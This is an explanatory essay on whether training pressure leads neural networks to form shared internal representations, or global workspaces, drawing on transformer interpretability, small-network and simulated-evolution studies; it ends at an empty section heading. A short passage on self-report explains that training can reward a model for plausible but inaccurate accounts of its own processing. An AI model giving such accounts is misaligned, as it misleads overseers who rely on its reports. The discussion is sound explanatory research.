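# Does capability pressure produce shared working representations in neural networks?

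## The claim, and what is needed to understand it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its tasks well, and nobody writes the steps between input and output by hand. Those steps produce intermediate results, which a network can handle in two broad ways. It can have separate machinery for each task, with each result in a form that only the next piece of that machinery can use, or it can have a *shared working representation*, an internal format for intermediate results that many parts of the network can use.

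An example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the difference. A language model, which is a network trained to predict text, has to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which never names the animal. A network with separate machinery could have a dedicated path from web-spinning to the number eight. A network with a shared format would represent "spider" in its internal activity, where the parts that hold facts about legs, diet and habitat could all use it. Both networks answer 8, so we can't tell from the answer alone which kind of network produced it.

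### The argument that training favours sharing

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, made this argument in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They reason that a common format is useful because it allows intermediate results to be "written once and read by many neural processes". They name three demands that make such a format useful to a language model: reasoning in several linked steps, using the same general operations across contexts, and answering questions about its own internal workings.

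The paper gives this list in a single sentence, but the reasoning behind it is easy to supply. In a chain of steps, each step has to produce its result in a form that the next can use. A general operation such as looking up a capital city should work whether the user named the country or only mentioned its currency, which is easier if the network represents the country in the same form in both cases. Questions about the model's own processing can concern almost anything it currently represents, so it needs a way to put many kinds of content into words. *Capability pressure* is the general name for demands like these, which training tasks place on a network and which favour internal structures that lower its error.

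By the end of the paper, Gurnee and colleagues make a stronger claim. They conclude that the organisation they found in Claude looks like "a solution that learning systems converge on" under the right computational pressures, rather than an accident of biology. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the Anthropic work, make a similarly strong claim. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they write that a global workspace may be "a universal computational solution to the problem of flexible processing". They list slightly different demands: chaining reasoning, reusing intermediate results, and reporting on one's own processing. Reuse means that many operations can use one result, whereas Gurnee and colleagues' second demand is for one operation to accept many different inputs. A common format would help with both.

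The agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because Dehaene and Naccache wrote at Anthropic's invitation, after several rounds of discussion with one of the paper's authors, and rely on the same experiments. Those experiments examined finished models and found a small set of internal patterns that Claude can report and reason with. Gurnee and colleagues present the three demands in the paper's introduction, as a reason to look for such patterns. They did not vary the demands to test their effect, and they say they do not know how early in training the structure emerges, whether it appears gradually or abruptly, or how it scales with model size. Anthropic writes in its summary that the structure arose "presumably because it was a useful way to organize computation", but this explanation remains a hypothesis.

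### Layers, attention and the residual stream

Nearly all the models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. This vector is the *residual stream*. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. At the start it encodes little more than the token itself. The model then applies its layers in a fixed order, and each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every token that could come next. "Reading" from the stream means multiplying it by a matrix of learned weights, and "writing" means adding a vector to it.

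A layer consists of a block of artificial neurons, which works on each position separately, and *attention*, which moves information between positions. The attention part contains many heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a vector from the stream at every position. It weights each earlier position's vector by how well that position matches the current one, then writes the weighted sum into the stream at the current position. In the sentence about webs, attention brings information about "spins webs" forward to the final word, where the model has to produce a number.

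Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. This shared channel does not guarantee a shared working representation, because different layers can encode information in it differently. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of the stream, and that two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact. Since every layer has its own matrices for reading and writing, an early layer and a late layer can also use a code that no other layer uses. The study *Talking Heads* found something like this in language models, where some layers write features to small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them from there.

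The design therefore supplies a shared channel but not the shared format that the claim is about. Room in the channel is also scarce. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers before that point and the layers after it each contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

### What "selected for" means without natural selection

People who discuss these networks often say that training "selects for" a structure. The phrase comes from biology, where organisms vary and reproduce at different rates. Training a language model involves no reproduction and usually only one network. The procedure is gradient descent. A *loss function* U measures how wrong the network's outputs are, calculus gives the direction in which a small change to the weights x would raise the loss fastest, and the procedure moves the weights a small step the opposite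 way:

x ← x − α∇U(x)

Here α sets the size of the step. Training repeats this an enormous number of times on different examples.

The borrowed phrase has some mathematical support. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed a simple evolutionary procedure that uses one network rather than a population. It adds random noise of variance σ² to all the network's weights at once and keeps the change if the loss falls. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the test is, and otherwise restores the old weights. Whitelam and colleagues proved that for very small mutations the weights move, on average, exactly as they would under gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. In simulations, the match also held approximately for mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and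 deep networks.

The proof covers only this simplest case. Whitelam and colleagues note that schemes which mutate populations of communicating networks, or change a network's wiring, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Applying a finding from a richer evolutionary simulation to language models therefore relies on an analogy that needs separate justification.

"Training selected for a shared format" should mean that training kept the weight changes that built up the format because they lowered the loss. The loss depends only on outputs, so a tidy internal organisation lowers it only by improving them. A useful structure can fail to appear if no series of small improvements leads to it from the starting weights. A structure can also appear without being selected, because the network's design imposed it or because it was a side effect of something else that did lower the loss.

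### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in a 1988 book. The theory starts from the observation that the brain runs a vast number of specialised processes in parallel and without awareness, yet a person can hold only about seven unrelated items in mind and can follow only one of two stories played into different ears. *In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars, 1997) compares the mind to a theatre, where little fits on the bright part of the stage but the entire audience can see what is there. In the theory, contents compete to enter a store with limited capacity, and whatever gets in is sent to many specialised processes at once, a step called *broadcast*. *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) turned the idea into a model of neurons. In this model, specialised processors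 do the routine work, while a scattered set of neurons with long-range connections amplifies some processors, suppresses others, and holds one representation at a time.

The 1998 paper also contains an early link between task demands and workspaces. Dehaene and colleagues simulated the Stroop task, in which a colour word appears in ink of another colour. Their network needed only direct connections to name a plain colour, or to read the word and ignore the ink. When the task changed to naming the ink and ignoring the word, the network made a run of errors and its workspace units became active. After a search of about 30 trials, it settled on a pattern that strengthened the colour signal and weakened the word signal. The modellers had built in the workspace beforehand, so the harder task only activated it. The claim about language models is considerably stronger, because it is that task demands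 caused the workspace to form.

In another respect, the claim is weaker than the theory. A shared working representation needs a common format and many components that can read it. It does not need limited capacity or competition for entry, although a network might have those too. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found the full architecture. A transformer has no obviously separate input processors, and its broadcast happens during one pass through the layers, whereas broadcast in the brain depends on signals that loop back. The claim concerns only how information moves and what the network can do with it, and leaves open whether any network has subjective experience.

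### Three things called integration

Integration means combining information from different parts of a network, but the term has at least three technical meanings in this literature, and readers can easily take evidence for one as evidence for another.

The most important sense of integration here is a *shared format*, which means that many parts of a network can use the same internal pattern for the same content. The natural test is to alter the pattern once and see whether many different uses of it change together.

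*Synergy* is a statistical property. If you toss two coins, neither coin alone tells you whether they match, but the two together do, so that information is synergistic. Information that either source would give by itself is redundant. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of depth vision, which needs both eyes. The paper measures synergy in language models by recording the size of each attention head's output over 100 generated tokens, then calculating how much information each pair of heads conveyed jointly and how much they duplicated. This measures how strongly the heads act but not what they write, so heads that share no format could still show high synergy. Broadcast alone should increase redundancy instead, because sending one message to many receivers makes copies.

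*Integrated information*, usually written Φ, is the central quantity in the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness. It is roughly how much of a physical system's causal power over its own past and future states disappears when the system is cut into parts at its weakest point. Researchers have computed it for small agents evolved in simulation. Under this theory, a system in which signals only move forward has a Φ of zero, however many of its parts read the same message. Gurnee and colleagues accordingly say that their results have no bearing on theories that rest on physical causal structure. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use a method with a similar name, integrated information *decomposition*, or ΦID, but it measures synergy and redundancy over time, so a high ΦID score is not a high Φ.

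### Four questions for the evidence

A shared representation exists only if the same pattern of internal activity stands for the same content across different tasks and contexts. Finding "spider" in a model's activity does not establish this, since machinery dedicated to a single task might also represent the spider.

Even if such a pattern exists, other parts of the network may not use it. It could be a passive record of work done elsewhere, much as a scoreboard tracks a game without affecting it (Anthropic's comparison). Researchers test this by intervening on the network. In a *swap*, they replace one concept's pattern with another's and leave the rest of the activity alone. In an *ablation*, they remove a pattern or component to see what the network can no longer do. If the network used a separate copy of the concept for each kind of question, one swap would change at most one kind of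 answer.

A pattern that many parts of a network use may come from the network's design rather than from training. To check, researchers can compare a trained network with an untrained one of the same design, or follow a single network through training. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues followed synergy through training and found that it had no particular arrangement across the layers at first, then gradually became concentrated in the middle ones. This is good evidence that training produces the synergy, but for the reasons above, it doesn't settle where a shared format comes from.

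The hardest question is whether the three demands were the cause. Scarce room in the residual stream might favour writing a result once, even in a model that never had to reason in steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the format they found may follow words because producing words is the only action a language model can take. Human writing is also full of people reasoning step by step and reporting their thoughts, and a model that learns to predict it could pick up some of the same organisation. All of these influences are present in a commercial model's training run, and inspecting the model afterwards cannot separate their effects. Separating them requires training otherwise identical networks on tasks that differ in one demand and comparing what forms inside them.

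## What a shared format saves and what it costs in theory

Simple arithmetic shows when a shared format would reduce the work a network has to do for two of the three demands, reuse and chaining. The argument that it would also do so for self-report is weaker. However, tasks that share a representation can interfere with each other.

### Counting connections

Suppose several parts of a network can work out which country a text is about, one from the country's name, another from its currency and another from its capital. Other parts use the result to supply the language, the continent or the name of a neighbour. Call the first group writers and the second group readers. If every writer has its own code, each reader has to learn a separate translation for each writer, which makes n × m translations for n writers and m readers. With a common format, each part learns only one translation, to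 or from that format, which makes n + m. For 12 writers and 20 readers, a common format reduces the number of translations from 240 to 32.

A shared format reduces what each matrix that reads from a transformer's residual stream has to learn. It doesn't reduce the number of these matrices, because every component has its own either way. If 12 components each write France to the stream in a different format, a component that reads it needs weights that pick out 12 patterns instead of one. The separate formats also take up more of the stream, where room is scarce.

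A shared format saves nothing when few parts need to communicate. With n writers and one reader, private codes need n translations and a shared format needs n + 1. Even with 12 writers and 20 readers, private codes need fewer translations if fewer than 32 of the 240 pairs exchange anything. The count also treats all translations as equally hard to learn, which is doubtful, because a format shared by 20 readers has to carry whatever any of them might need, while a private code has to carry only what its one reader needs.

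### Chaining through an intermediate result

The arithmetic for chaining is similar, except that it counts stored facts. A network might have to answer questions about 100 animals, each with 10 identifying clues and 8 attributes to ask about. For the spider, "spins webs" is a clue and the number of legs is an attribute. A network that stores every answer directly needs one association for each combination of animal, clue and attribute, or 100 × 10 × 8 = 8,000. A network that first identifies the animal needs 1,000 associations from clues to animals and 800 from animals to attributes, or 1,800 in total.

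The intermediate step also lets the network answer questions that were not in its training data. It might learn from questions about diet that web-spinning indicates a spider, and from questions with other clues that a spider has eight legs. It can then give the number of legs of a web-spinning animal, whereas direct storage has no entry for that combination. This works only if the part that identifies the spider and the part that recalls its number of legs use the same pattern for "spider", so chaining favours a shared format as well as an intermediate step.

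*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) makes the same comparison for two-hop questions, such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", whose answers depend on an unstated intermediate fact. Let N be the number of people and R the number of relations, such as mother or boss. Picking out one person from N takes log N bits, so storing every two-hop answer separately takes about N·R²·log N bits. A network that stores each person's relations once and does two lookups needs only about N·R·log N bits. With the 17 relations in the paper's main dataset, the second method needs a seventeenth of the memory.

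A transformer can't get that whole saving. Information passes through its layers once, so a model that has looked up Bob's mother in an early layer can't return to that layer to look up her boss. It needs another copy of the facts in a later layer, which reduces the saving from a factor of R to about R/2. Johnston and colleagues trained small transformers on invented personal profiles and found that the amount they could learn fitted the two-copy scheme best. So a network can use the same format for results that different parts of it produce.

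Saving memory does not guarantee that a model will use a format researchers can find. Johnston and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the intermediate person in the models' internal activity. The probes did no better on models that seemed to combine facts than on models that had apparently memorised the answers.

### Why shared routes can learn faster

Needing fewer associations helps a solution under gradient descent only if it also lowers the loss sooner or further. The two-step method in the animal example could well do so, because many different questions train each of its links. Questions about all 8 attributes help train the link from "spins webs" to "spider", and questions with all 10 clues help train the link from "spider" to "eight legs". A direct association from "spins webs" to "eight legs" improves only when a question pairs that clue with that attribute.

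Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, worked out the mathematics of this effect for a simplified kind of network. Its layers only multiply and add, and switches determine which parts are active for each input. The network has M groups of inputs and M groups of outputs, and it has to apply the same mapping from any input group to any output group, which makes M² possible routes. A hidden pathway can serve a single route or many. If P is the number of routes that pass through it, its weights grow during training according to

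τ dB₁/dt = (√P / M²) · B₁B₂ · (S − B₂B₁²D)

τ dB₂/dt = (P / M²) · B₁² · (S − B₂B₁²D)

B₁ is the strength of the weights leading into and out of the hidden pathway, and B₂ is the strength of the weights inside it. S measures how strongly the inputs predict the correct outputs, D measures how much the inputs vary, and τ sets the timescale. The bracket is the error that remains. With M = 10, the factor P/M² is 1 for a pathway that serves all 100 routes and 1/100 for a private one. If a network contains both kinds, the shared pathway removes most of the error before the private ones have learned much, leaving them little to learn from.

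In simulations with M = 10, the shared pathways reliably dominated once training covered about 40% of the routes. The networks could then handle routes they had not been trained on. Saxe and colleagues found roughly the same threshold with two standard image datasets, in tests with up to 10,000 combinations of altered inputs and outputs.

The result also depends on the size of the initial weights. Networks that started with small weights developed a common representation, but when the initial weights were large, the random connections were already rich enough to fit the training data, and the internal representations hardly changed. Those networks did well on every route they had been trained on and failed on the others, so a low training loss doesn't show that a network has a shared representation.

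The researchers made the problem easier in two ways. They set the switches themselves, whereas a transformer has to learn where to send information. In the mathematical analysis, they also gave all the routes the same underlying mapping, which guaranteed a common structure to find.

### When the assumptions fail

The case for sharing depends on three assumptions that can each fail: many combinations appear in training, capacity or training time is scarce, and gradient descent can find the shared solution.

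In the animal example, direct storage needs 100 associations for each pairing of a clue with an attribute that training uses. There are 80 possible pairings. If training uses fewer than 18 of them, direct storage needs fewer associations than the 1,800 required by the two-step method. Direct storage also helps sooner when a question is frequent. If questions about the legs of web-spinning animals come up constantly, one direct association lowers the loss immediately, while the two-step method helps only after both steps work. A network may well end up with both, using the two-step method for most questions and a few dozen memorised direct associations for the most common ones.

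It is harder to judge whether weights are scarce enough to favor a shared format. Johnston and colleagues start from an earlier finding that transformers can store about 2 bits per weight, although they measured about 1.6 in their own networks on single facts. If each answer in the animal example is one of 100 possibilities, it takes about 6.6 bits to store. At 2 bits per weight, direct storage would then need about 27,000 weights and the two-step method about 6,000. Their smallest network had 250,000 weights, enough to store all 8,000 answers directly, so any pressure to share would have to come from limited training or from questions in new combinations. Large language models have billions of weights, but they also have vastly more to store, and much of their training text combines familiar facts in new ways.

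Johnston and colleagues also produced a clear case in which the networks did not learn the better solution. They cut the number of relations from 17 to 4 but kept ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question, which asks for a single fact. Fewer relations allow fewer distinct two-hop questions, so each one appeared 2.5 times as often as any given one-hop question. By the same calculation, the ratio with 17 relations is about 0.6. The networks trained with 4 relations learned almost nothing about the single facts. Their measured capacity matched the amount expected if they had memorised each two-hop answer separately, and they failed on every kind of question held back from training.

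Johnston and colleagues think that the networks began by memorising two-hop answers, because this lowered the loss fastest, and continued until they had no capacity left. Learning the single facts would then have meant losing some memorised answers, which would have raised the loss before it could fall. They inferred this from the finished networks' performance, so it is a hypothesis, but it fits the results. In principle, these networks had enough capacity to do much better by combining facts. Capability pressure favoured a shared intermediate result in the long run, but early in training it led the networks away from one.

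### Why self-report is the weakest demand

When a language model learns to predict text, the correct continuation of "I was just thinking about" depends on the writer's thoughts, not on the model's own computation. Similarly, a textbook may explain that you add 36 and 59 by adding the units and carrying the one. A model lowers its loss by reproducing that explanation, whether or not it adds numbers that way itself. Training on ordinary text therefore seldom rewards a model for giving accurate answers about its own processing, and sometimes rewards it for giving inaccurate ones.

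Later training as an assistant can include more questions addressed to the model. But the people or programs that grade the answers usually can't compare them with the model's internal activity, so they reward a plausible answer as much as a true one. Questions about confidence are an exception, because a grader can check how often the model is right when it expresses high confidence.

The counting argument suggests that the ability to report could be a by-product of sharing instead of a cause. If the earlier example had one more reader, a part that puts results into words, it would need 12 new translations with private codes but only one with a common format. A network that already shares a format for reuse or chaining could therefore describe the contents with little extra machinery. Consistent with this view, Gurnee and colleagues report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace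 in Language Models* that the structure they identified was already present in a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Training to answer questions as an assistant can't have been necessary for it.

### Interference between tasks

People can learn to repeat speech aloud while typing from a printed page, but even after long practice they find it virtually impossible to type what they hear while reading the page aloud. Shaffer reported this contrast in 1975, and *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, by Musslick, Saxe and colleagues, explains it by shared representations. Repeating speech needs only the sounds of words, and copying text needs only their spelling. Typing from speech and reading aloud each need both, so the two streams of words compete for the same representations.

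The same group had already measured this kind of interference in small networks in *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures* (Musslick, Saxe and colleagues, 2017). Each network had 45 input units for the stimulus, nine units that specified the task, 100 hidden units, and 15 output units in three groups of five. Each of the nine tasks required the network to use five of the stimulus values to switch on the correct unit in one output group. Tasks with different output groups shared between zero and five of these values, and the researchers trained 100 networks at each of the six levels of overlap, always on one task at a time.

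The more inputs the tasks had in common, the more similar their internal representations became. When the networks had to perform two tasks at once, those with the most sharing made the most errors. To see why, suppose tasks A and B use the same inputs but send their answers to different output groups. Performing A activates the representation that B also uses, which sends an unwanted signal to B's output group. If another task, C, needs that output group at the same time, the two signals interfere.

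Musslick and colleagues also derived a formula for the trade-off in a simplified version of the network:

t² ∝ Q / M

Here t is the number of training steps needed to learn all the tasks, M is the number of tasks that draw on the same input, and Q is the largest number of tasks the network can perform at once. When M = 9, a network with fully shared representations (Q = 1) learns three times as fast as one with fully separate representations (Q = 9), but it can perform only one task at a time rather than nine.

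The similarity of the tasks, rather than shared representations, could still explain both the fast learning and the interference in these results. To test this, Musslick and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed the starting weights, so that some networks began with more similar representations for different tasks. When the tasks used identical inputs, those networks learned faster but were worse at doing two tasks at once. When the tasks had less in common, the gain in speed shrank but the interference remained, so sharing can do more harm than good when tasks are only superficially similar.

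Training can also separate representations. In *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, Musslick and colleagues trained some networks only on single tasks, and tasks with the same input developed nearly identical representations. Other networks spent up to 80% of their training on three tasks at once, with stimuli that called for conflicting responses. At the highest proportion, the tasks' representations separated completely, and the networks took longer to learn. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) reports similar effects in deeper networks with more complex tasks. Making a network bigger helps little, because the number of tasks it can perform at once grows far more slowly than the number of its units.

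Whether sharing is worth the interference depends on how often several tasks arrive together. Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, calculated what an ideal decision-maker should do. Their imaginary agent earns one point for each correct answer. If it relies on shared representations it has to perform tasks in sequence, and it loses C points on the second task, 2C on the third, and so on. Sharing is the better choice as long as C stays below

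C* = 2E[α] · (1 − F_separate / F_shared) / E[α(α − 1)]

where α is the number of tasks that arrive together, E stands for an average, and each F is the expected number of successes with that kind of representation over the whole period. In their simulations, 70% of trials brought one task, and two, three and four tasks came up 10% of the time each. This gives E[α] = 1.6 and E[α(α − 1)] = 2. If separate representations would produce half as many successes, because they take longer to learn, then C* is 0.8. The agent should share unless each place in the queue costs more than four-fifths of a point.

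Over a wide range of settings, the agent gave up the eventual ability to multitask in return for faster learning. The model assumes that shared representations speed up learning, so it isn't evidence that they do. The agent also plans ahead, unlike gradient descent, which would favour fast learning even where the long-run loss outweighed the gain.

Interference should be less of a problem in a language model than in these networks. The model produces one token at a time, so training never requires two answers at once. Attention also lets it retrieve earlier results when it needs them, so the shared format doesn't have to hold everything at the same time. But at each token, the model may still have to track the grammar, the length of the line, an open quotation mark and the topic in a single pass through the layers. These jobs could disrupt one another if they used the same representation,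 and most of their results have only one or two uses, so sharing would save little.

### Why the shared set might be small

Interference gives one reason for a common format to hold only a few items at a time, a limit the counting argument doesn't explain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed another in *The Consciousness Prior* (2017), several years before researchers looked for a workspace in language models. The paper starts from the observation that many useful statements about the world involve very few variables. For example, nobody can predict every pixel in a video of a collapsing pile of blocks, but it may be easy to predict whether the blocks will land on the table or the floor.

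A *prior*, in this context, is an assumption built into training that favours some solutions over others. Bengio uses "conscious" for whatever a system is attending to and can use for reasoning, action and speech, and he sets aside the question of subjective experience. The proposed system has a very large internal state h, which summarises everything it currently represents. At each time t, an attention mechanism selects a few elements of h to form a much smaller state c:

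c_t = C(h_t, c_{t−1}, z_t)

The choice depends on the previous small state and on random noise z, which lets the system explore different combinations. Another network later checks whether the statement in c agrees with what happened. The system can also turn c into a sentence, since a sentence also mentions only a few concepts. Training would reward small selections that make good predictions, which should push the large state to represent the world using variables that are useful in many such statements.

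*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) extends the idea to knowledge itself. It claims that the facts people can conveniently put into words form a sparse factor graph, a web of constraints that each link only a few variables. Reasoning with such facts requires only a few variables at each step. The paper suggests that evolution may have enforced this structure by keeping working memory small.

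Bengio's paper contains no experiments and leaves a central problem open. An attention mechanism rewarded only for accurate predictions would always choose trivial facts that are easy to predict. Bengio proposes that engineers add a training term that favours small, useful selections, whereas the claim about language models is that ordinary training produced something similar without one. His argument explains why a small shared set would be useful to a system that reasons about the world, but not why gradient descent would find it without the added term.

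### What the theory predicts

A network trained on many kinds of text should use a shared format where many sources of information have to serve many uses, in combinations that change from one text to the next. It should use private circuits for routine work, where the same input nearly always leads to the same use, especially if that work has to run alongside other tasks. If researchers trained identical networks on the same facts and varied only how freely the facts were combined, the networks trained on more varied combinations should rely more on shared patterns. Removing those patterns should then hurt performance on unusual combinations much more than on familiar ones.

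The theories disagree about whether shared or separate representations appear first. Saxe and colleagues argue that shared pathways learn first because they get the most practice. Musslick and colleagues likewise expect tasks to begin with shared representations that need careful control, and to gain separate, automatic ones after long practice. The trapped networks of Johnston and colleagues, however, apparently went straight to memorising. This may be because they were trained on each complete question more often than on the facts needed to work it out.

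Gurnee and colleagues drew a similar division from experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They suggest that Claude uses its shared patterns when it has to pass a result to whichever operation the context calls for, and bypasses them when the processing is automatic. They don't know how general this rule is and can't tell in advance which kind a new task will be. The arithmetic could make the rule more precise, since it depends on how many combinations occur and how often. Researchers can control both numbers in an artificial dataset, but estimating them for a commercial model's training text is much harder.

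## Evidence from simulated evolution and small networks trained on many tasks

With a small network, researchers can choose how many tasks it learns and what each task requires, repeat the training dozens of times, and inspect every unit. Several groups have done this, some with simulated evolution and some with gradient descent. They found good evidence that networks reuse internal codes across related tasks. In one case, however, pressure to perform well produced nothing reusable until the researchers penalized connections.

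### Evolving brains for a maze

In *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) evolved simple simulated animals, or animats, to get through a maze. Each had a "brain" of 12 binary units: six sensors, two motor units and four internal units that could store information. The maze was a series of walls, each with a door in a random place. While an animat stood in a doorway, one sensor indicated whether the next door lay to the right. The signal disappeared when the animat moved on, so the animat had to remember it to use it.

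Edlund and colleagues ran the evolution 64 times, each time starting from 300 random brains and continuing for 50,000 generations. Animats that got further had more offspring, and mutations altered the wiring and logic of their brains. The researchers then compared each run's final score with six measures of how the brains processed information. A form of integrated information had the highest rank correlation with the scores, at 0.937, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The other five correlations ranged from 0.335 to 0.784.

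A single bit of memory accounted for much of the difference between runs, since no animat could score above 70% of the maximum without using the door signal. A follow-up, *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness* (2013), found that the minimum complexity among animats of a given fitness also rises with fitness, which suggests that success required some complexity. But every population faced the same kind of maze, so neither result shows what would have evolved under a different demand.

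### What integrated information measures

An example with two units shows how the measure works. Suppose that A and B can each be on or off, that all four combinations are equally likely, and that at every step each unit copies the other's previous state. The pair's present state then determines its previous state, which is 2 bits of information. Neither unit's present state gives any information about its own past, because it was copied from the other unit, so all 2 bits count as integrated information. If each unit copies itself instead, the pair still carries 2 bits, but each unit accounts for one of them and the integrated information is zero.

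Edlund and colleagues searched for the division of the brain into parts that loses the least information, then used a subtraction of this kind. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) used Φ, a later and stricter version that disables the connections across the weakest cut in only one direction. If A and B copy each other, a cut in either direction loses information. But if A gets its state from outside and B copies A, no connection runs from B to A, so cutting that direction loses nothing and Φ is zero.

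The same reasoning explains why every feedforward network has a Φ of zero, however capable it is. Its signals never loop back, so there is always a direction in which no signal travels, and a cut in that direction changes nothing.

The choice of version affects how to read the maze result. Under the subtraction method, the one-way pair scores 1 bit, because B's present state reveals A's past state while neither unit reveals its own past. A high score in the maze experiment therefore doesn't require loops. Edlund and colleagues found that the most integrated part of a brain usually contained only sensor and motor units, and occasionally the memory unit. In their best animat, the main navigation circuit was feedforward and only one of the four internal units did anything useful. The correlation of 0.937 is therefore evidence that successful animats combined several sources of information, but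 it doesn't show that their brains had a common format.

### Making the task need more memory

Albantakis and colleagues varied the demands of the task. Their animats had eight binary units: two sensors, four hidden units and two motors. Blocks drifted sideways as they fell, and the animat had to catch some sizes and avoid others. The sensors had a one-unit gap between them, so only a block at least three units wide could trigger both at once. The researchers ran the evolution 50 times for each of four tasks, for 60,000 generations per run.

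| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average final score | Average correlation of Φ with score during evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 83% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 80% | 0.50 |

In Task 1, an animat can distinguish the two block sizes from a single sensor reading, but it needs memory to determine which way a block is drifting. Task 4 requires it to combine at least three successive readings. Average Φ was higher in Task 4 than in Task 1, even though the animats performed worse.

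The difference is clearer among the most successful brains. In Task 1, seven of the 13 runs that reached a perfect score ended with a Φ of zero, compared with only six of 22 in Task 2. No run solved Task 4 perfectly, but all eight that scored above 90% had integrated brains, and the best brain with a Φ of zero scored 89.8%.

These tasks differ in more than memory, so Albantakis and colleagues also ran Task 1 with one of the two sensors disabled. The animats then needed memory to tell the blocks apart, and integration rose to about the level of Task 4. Disabling a motor also raised integration. Random errors in 1% of sensor readings made no difference on average. In the 20 runs that performed best with the errors, brains had more internal mechanisms, but the other differences were not statistically significant. *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated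 animats* (2020) reports a later experiment with groups of animats, in which Φ was significantly lower in the two set-ups where an animat's score did not depend on the others.

The sensor experiment is good causal evidence that a harder problem can change how a brain is organised, but the effect depended on the brain's size. Albantakis and colleagues point out that a modular brain with a Φ of zero could in principle solve any of the tasks, given enough units and time steps. With only four hidden units, animats had few ways to remember a longer sequence unless those units sent signals back and forth. A transformer can look up earlier tokens directly through attention, so we shouldn't expect longer sequences to push a language model towards the loops that evolved in these animats.

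### When evolution produces separate modules

Other researchers have tried to evolve modules, which are groups of units with many connections inside the group and few to the rest of the network. Simulated evolution usually produces tangled networks instead. According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), tangled solutions are far more numerous than modular ones and usually perform better. Even a population that starts with modules soon loses them, because adding some connection between modules can almost always raise fitness.

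In 2005, Kashtan and Alon got modules to evolve by repeatedly changing the goal while keeping its subproblems the same. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015) notes that this works only when the goal changes at certain rates and can fail in other types of network.

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) kept the goal fixed and added a penalty for connections. The networks took eight pixels as input and had to detect whether the left and right halves both contained an object. In 50 runs of 25,000 generations, selection favoured only correct answers. In another 50 runs, it sometimes favoured short connections as well. The penalty raised a standard modularity score from 0.18 to 0.42. This score compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. The left and right inputs ended up in different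 modules in 56% of the runs with the penalty and in none of the runs without it.

Separate modules made intermediate results easier to reuse in these experiments. In 39% of the runs that penalized connections, one unit correctly signalled whether the left half contained an object and another did the same for the right half. When Clune and colleagues changed the goal from "both halves" to "either half", networks that had evolved with the penalty typically adapted in 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. For the reverse change, the figures were 12 and about 220.

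Without the cost, no run produced such a pair of units, yet the typical network still got 98% of the answers right. This is a problem for a simple version of the claim about capability pressure, because the task required the networks to combine two intermediate results, but selection for performance alone did not make them represent either result in a form that was easy to reuse. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) similarly found that networks whose modules form a hierarchy evolved only when connections had a cost, even if the task was hierarchical.

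Clune's networks evolved by mutations that changed their wiring, so the result applies to gradient descent only by analogy. However, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, found a comparable effect in networks trained by gradient descent. They trained a network with three hidden layers to compute five functions of two numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). They added a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, then disabled weights one at a time to see which functions each affected.

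Weights in the early layers tended to serve several functions, while those in the deepest layer came to specialise. With a strong penalty, that layer's specialisation score rose from 0.52 to 0.88 between 1,000 and 5,000 passes through the training data. Without a penalty, it ended at 0.28. Shi and colleagues could also connect the specialised parts along new paths to carry out the composite calculation, without further training.

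A penalty that mainly shrinks weights, without removing them, produced much less specialisation. It resembles the weight decay developers commonly use to train language models, so we can't assume that ordinary training would produce the same modules. The set-up may also have encouraged separation, because the network had to give all five answers at once. Experiments by Musslick and colleagues showed that shared representations interfere most in that situation.

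### Reused parts in networks trained on many tasks

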